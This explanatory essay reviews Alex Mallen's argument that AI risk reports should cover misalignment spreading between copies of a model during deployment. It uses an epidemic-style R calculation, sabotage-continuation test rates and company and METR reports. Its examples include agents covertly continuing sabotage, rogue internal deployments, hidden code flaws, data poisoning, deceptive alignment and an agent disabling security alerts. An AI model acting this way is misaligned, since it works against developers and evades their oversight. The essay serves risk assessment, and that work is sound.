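In *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, Alex Mallen argues that companies' risk assessments should cover misalignment that spreads while an AI is deployed. The piece is from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they might be misaligned. Mallen is concerned about what he calls consistent adversarial misalignment, in which an AI works against its developers across most of its activity, not just in occasional sessions. He thinks the most plausible way for this to happen in the near future starts with an AI whose motivations really are mostly good.

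In his scenario, a copy of the model adopts a dangerous goal in an unusual context, perhaps because someone has given it a particularly ambitious real-world task. The goal then reaches other copies through something they share, such as a codebase, a memory or the internet, and those copies adopt it and pass it on.

An audit before release could easily miss the start of this process because the context may be rare and may depend on circumstances that a test doesn't reproduce. For example, an agent might consider acquiring far more computing power only when that would be possible and would help with its task. Mallen also suggests, more speculatively, that more capable models may arrive at ambitious goals by reflecting on what they want to achieve, which is similar to Herd's concern about SuperClaude.

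Mallen compares this with deceptive alignment, in which a model acquires a bad goal in training and behaves well until it is deployed. Such a model has to hide its goal through nearly all of its training and audits. In Mallen's scenario, the model doesn't yet have the goal during the audit, so less capable AIs might be able to fail in this way.

He thinks ambitious, long-term goals are especially likely to spread, because an agent that holds one can get more done if other copies work towards it too. The library migration is not an ambitious goal, but it could still spread by accident. If the agent writes in a shared guide for contributors that the team is replacing the library, other agents will probably help. Even a model with excellent dispositions might do so, because the migration would look like the team's decision.

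Mallen argues that changing the text a model reads may be enough for a goal to take hold, even if the model is stateless, and the experiments on inherited drift support this.

Mallen's main real-world example is Grok, xAI's chatbot, which for a time often called itself MechaHitler on X. This is reasonable evidence that a trait can spread through public text, but much weaker evidence that an objective can, because a model can repeat a name without working towards anything. Mallen thinks consistent adversarial misalignment is still quite unlikely with current AIs, which are too unreliable and too poor at long-term planning and stealth.

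Researchers also disagree about how much of the danger comes from rare misbehaviour. In *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?* (November 2026), RohanS was about 90% confident that today's AIs try to do roughly what their developers and users intend on the vast majority of inputs, but believed that bad behaviour on the rest could be enough for a more than 10% chance of existential catastrophe. Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that most of the risk comes from AIs that consistently have large-scale unintended goals, but that rare bad goals make such AIs considerably more likely. One way rare bad goals could do this is by spreading during deployment. If such spread is common, the two positions are closer than they appear.

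### When would a goal spread?

Epidemiologists describe the spread of a disease by the average number of people that each infected person infects, and the same calculation works for goals. Let R be the average number of further sessions that pick up a goal from each session that has it. If R is below 1, each outbreak dies out after reaching an average of

1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R)

sessions, counting the one where it began. If R is above 1, an outbreak can keep growing until it runs out of sessions to reach or someone stops it. It may still die out early by chance. The table assumes that the number of sessions each one affects follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent rare events.

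| R | Average size of an outbreak | Chance that an outbreak keeps growing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 sessions | 0% |
| 0.9 | 10 sessions | 0% |
| 1.1 | No fixed limit | 18% |
| 2 | No fixed limit | 80% |

Suppose one session in a million adopts a dangerous goal on its own. A developer who tests 10,000 separate sessions has a 1% chance of including one. A deployment of five million sessions will contain about five. If each affected session spreads the goal to an average of 0.5 others (R = 0.5), about ten sessions will be affected in total, which is still a very low rate. If R is 2, there is a 98% chance that at least one of the outbreaks keeps growing. The developer can't distinguish between these cases by testing more separate sessions, because separate sessions can't affect each other.

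In the UK AI Security Institute's tests of whether models continue sabotage already under way, Mythos Preview did so 7% of the time and Opus 4.6 did so 3% of the time. If every affected session left behind a history that 20 others had to continue, these rates would give an R of 20 · 0.07 = 1.4 for Mythos Preview and 20 · 0.03 = 0.6 for Opus 4.6. Most of Mythos Preview's continuations were covert, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*.

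Real values are probably much lower, since a remark in a shared file should influence an agent less than a transcript it takes for its own work. But the example shows why a rate of a few percent can matter, and why roughly doubling it can change the result completely. R also depends on how many agents read the same files, which a company can increase without training a new model.

A developer might respond that no goal has ever spread this way in its deployments. Mallen considers this argument somewhat reasonable if the next deployment resembles the last few. He trusts it less as models become more capable, because he expects greater capability to eventually make such spread possible. In the table, the average outbreak grows from 2 sessions to 10 as R rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and either size is easy to miss among millions of sessions. If R then rises slightly further, past 1, an outbreak can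 keep growing instead of dying out. A record without serious incidents is therefore better evidence if it includes an estimate of R.

Another possible response is that an agent that picks up a goal by accident doesn't choose when this happens, so its early attempts to spread the goal would probably fail and alert the developer. Mallen replies that agents may mainly try to spread a goal when they have a good opportunity, because they have less reason to act without one. He makes an exception for goals that concern only the current task, since an agent with such a goal can't wait for a better opportunity and may take greater risks.

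### Which reports consider it

Mallen went through the documents that five companies had published about particular models.

| Document | Does it assess the risk of losing control of the model? | Does it discuss spread during deployment? |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 system card | Not in substance | No |
| xAI's Grok 4.1 model card | Not in substance | No |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 system card | Not in substance, though it reports much more relevant evidence | No |
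| Meta's Muse Spark safety report | Yes | No |
| Anthropic's Claude Mythos risk report | Yes | Yes |

A company may have considered the problem even if a model's system card doesn't mention it. Google DeepMind, for example, acknowledges related concerns about goal drift in a general paper on its approach to safety. But a general paper doesn't provide a risk estimate for the model the company is about to use.

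In the Mythos report, Anthropic argued that misalignment was unlikely to spread through the deployment unnoticed, mainly because the model wasn't good enough at making long-term plans and carrying them out stealthily. Mallen largely agrees, but he criticizes the report's later sections, including the overall risk assessment, for not mentioning this argument. He worries that Anthropic will neglect the point once models become better planners.

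He argues that Anthropic's overall assessment implicitly assumes that a model's motivations on the first day are representative of its motivations for the rest of the deployment. He asks Anthropic to discuss in that assessment whether the motivations will remain stable throughout the deployment, and to treat the spread of misalignment between copies as a separate pathway to harm.

The eight pathways in the August report do not include a goal spreading between copies of a model, though some come close. A misaligned model might insert hidden flaws into code to help later models, or poison their training data, and in either case its goal could outlast it. Another pathway is a rogue deployment, in which copies of the model keep running inside the company without permission. These pathways all start with a model that acts against the company, but a goal can also spread through an honest note in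 a shared file.

OpenAI relies more on monitoring how its models behave in use. It has reported a case in which a user told an agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent disabled security alerts because it took the instruction to cover them. The agent was apparently trying to obey, but it adopted an objective the user probably never had in mind. A company that tests only for hostile intentions could miss such a case.

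OpenAI also tests whether GPT-6.2 carries out an unauthorized request from another agent. This measures part of what R depends on, but it would not cover a goal that one agent describes as settled policy and another adopts without being asked. OpenAI says it is working to extend its tests to longer interactions, and it warns that evidence that justified confidence in one generation of models may not be enough for the next.

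### Safe because of good goals or because of limited ability?

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the August argument on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but they attributed this mostly to the models' limited capabilities, not to alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one.

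Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it assesses the argument and adds no new measurements of the models. Anthropic could have redacted or blocked the review but did neither.

Two assessors can give a model the same risk rating while disagreeing widely about how likely it is to adopt a dangerous goal. This can happen when each estimates the risk of a catastrophe as the chance that the model adopts such a goal, multiplied by the chance that it would succeed.

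| | Chance of a dangerous goal | Chance of success today | Risk today | Risk if the chance of success rises to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor who trusts the model's goals | 0.1% | 10% | 0.01% | 0.05% |
| Assessor who trusts its limits | 10% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 5% |

Both assessors would give the model the same rating today, but for a more capable model with the same goals, the second assessor's estimate of the danger would be a hundred times the first's. Jurkovic and colleagues are closer to the second assessor, as are Mallen's reasons for accepting Anthropic's conclusion about Mythos. In both cases, the rating is weak evidence that agents will keep the goals they start with.

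Limits on capability may also disappear quickly. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, drew on much more internal data. METR again agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thought that those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and that the company had understated the acceleration. If models help to build their successors, an argument based on what models can't do may need revising before the next scheduled report.

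How often companies assess their models therefore matters, as well as what they test. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study published in May, assessed the AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over four weeks for the risk of rogue deployments. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) concludes that repeating such company-wide assessments is a much more promising way to evaluate misalignment risk than the current practice of assessing one model when it goes public.

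Only an assessment made after release can include goals that an agent adopts in deployment. But repeating the assessment wouldn't be enough to distinguish the keepers from the switchers described earlier. Assessors would also have to follow particular agents, along with their notes and shared files, from one assessment to the next.

They could also give the original alignment assessment to agents that have been working for a month and to fresh copies of the same model. Because the weights would be identical, a consistent difference in the results would have to come from what the agents had accumulated since they started.
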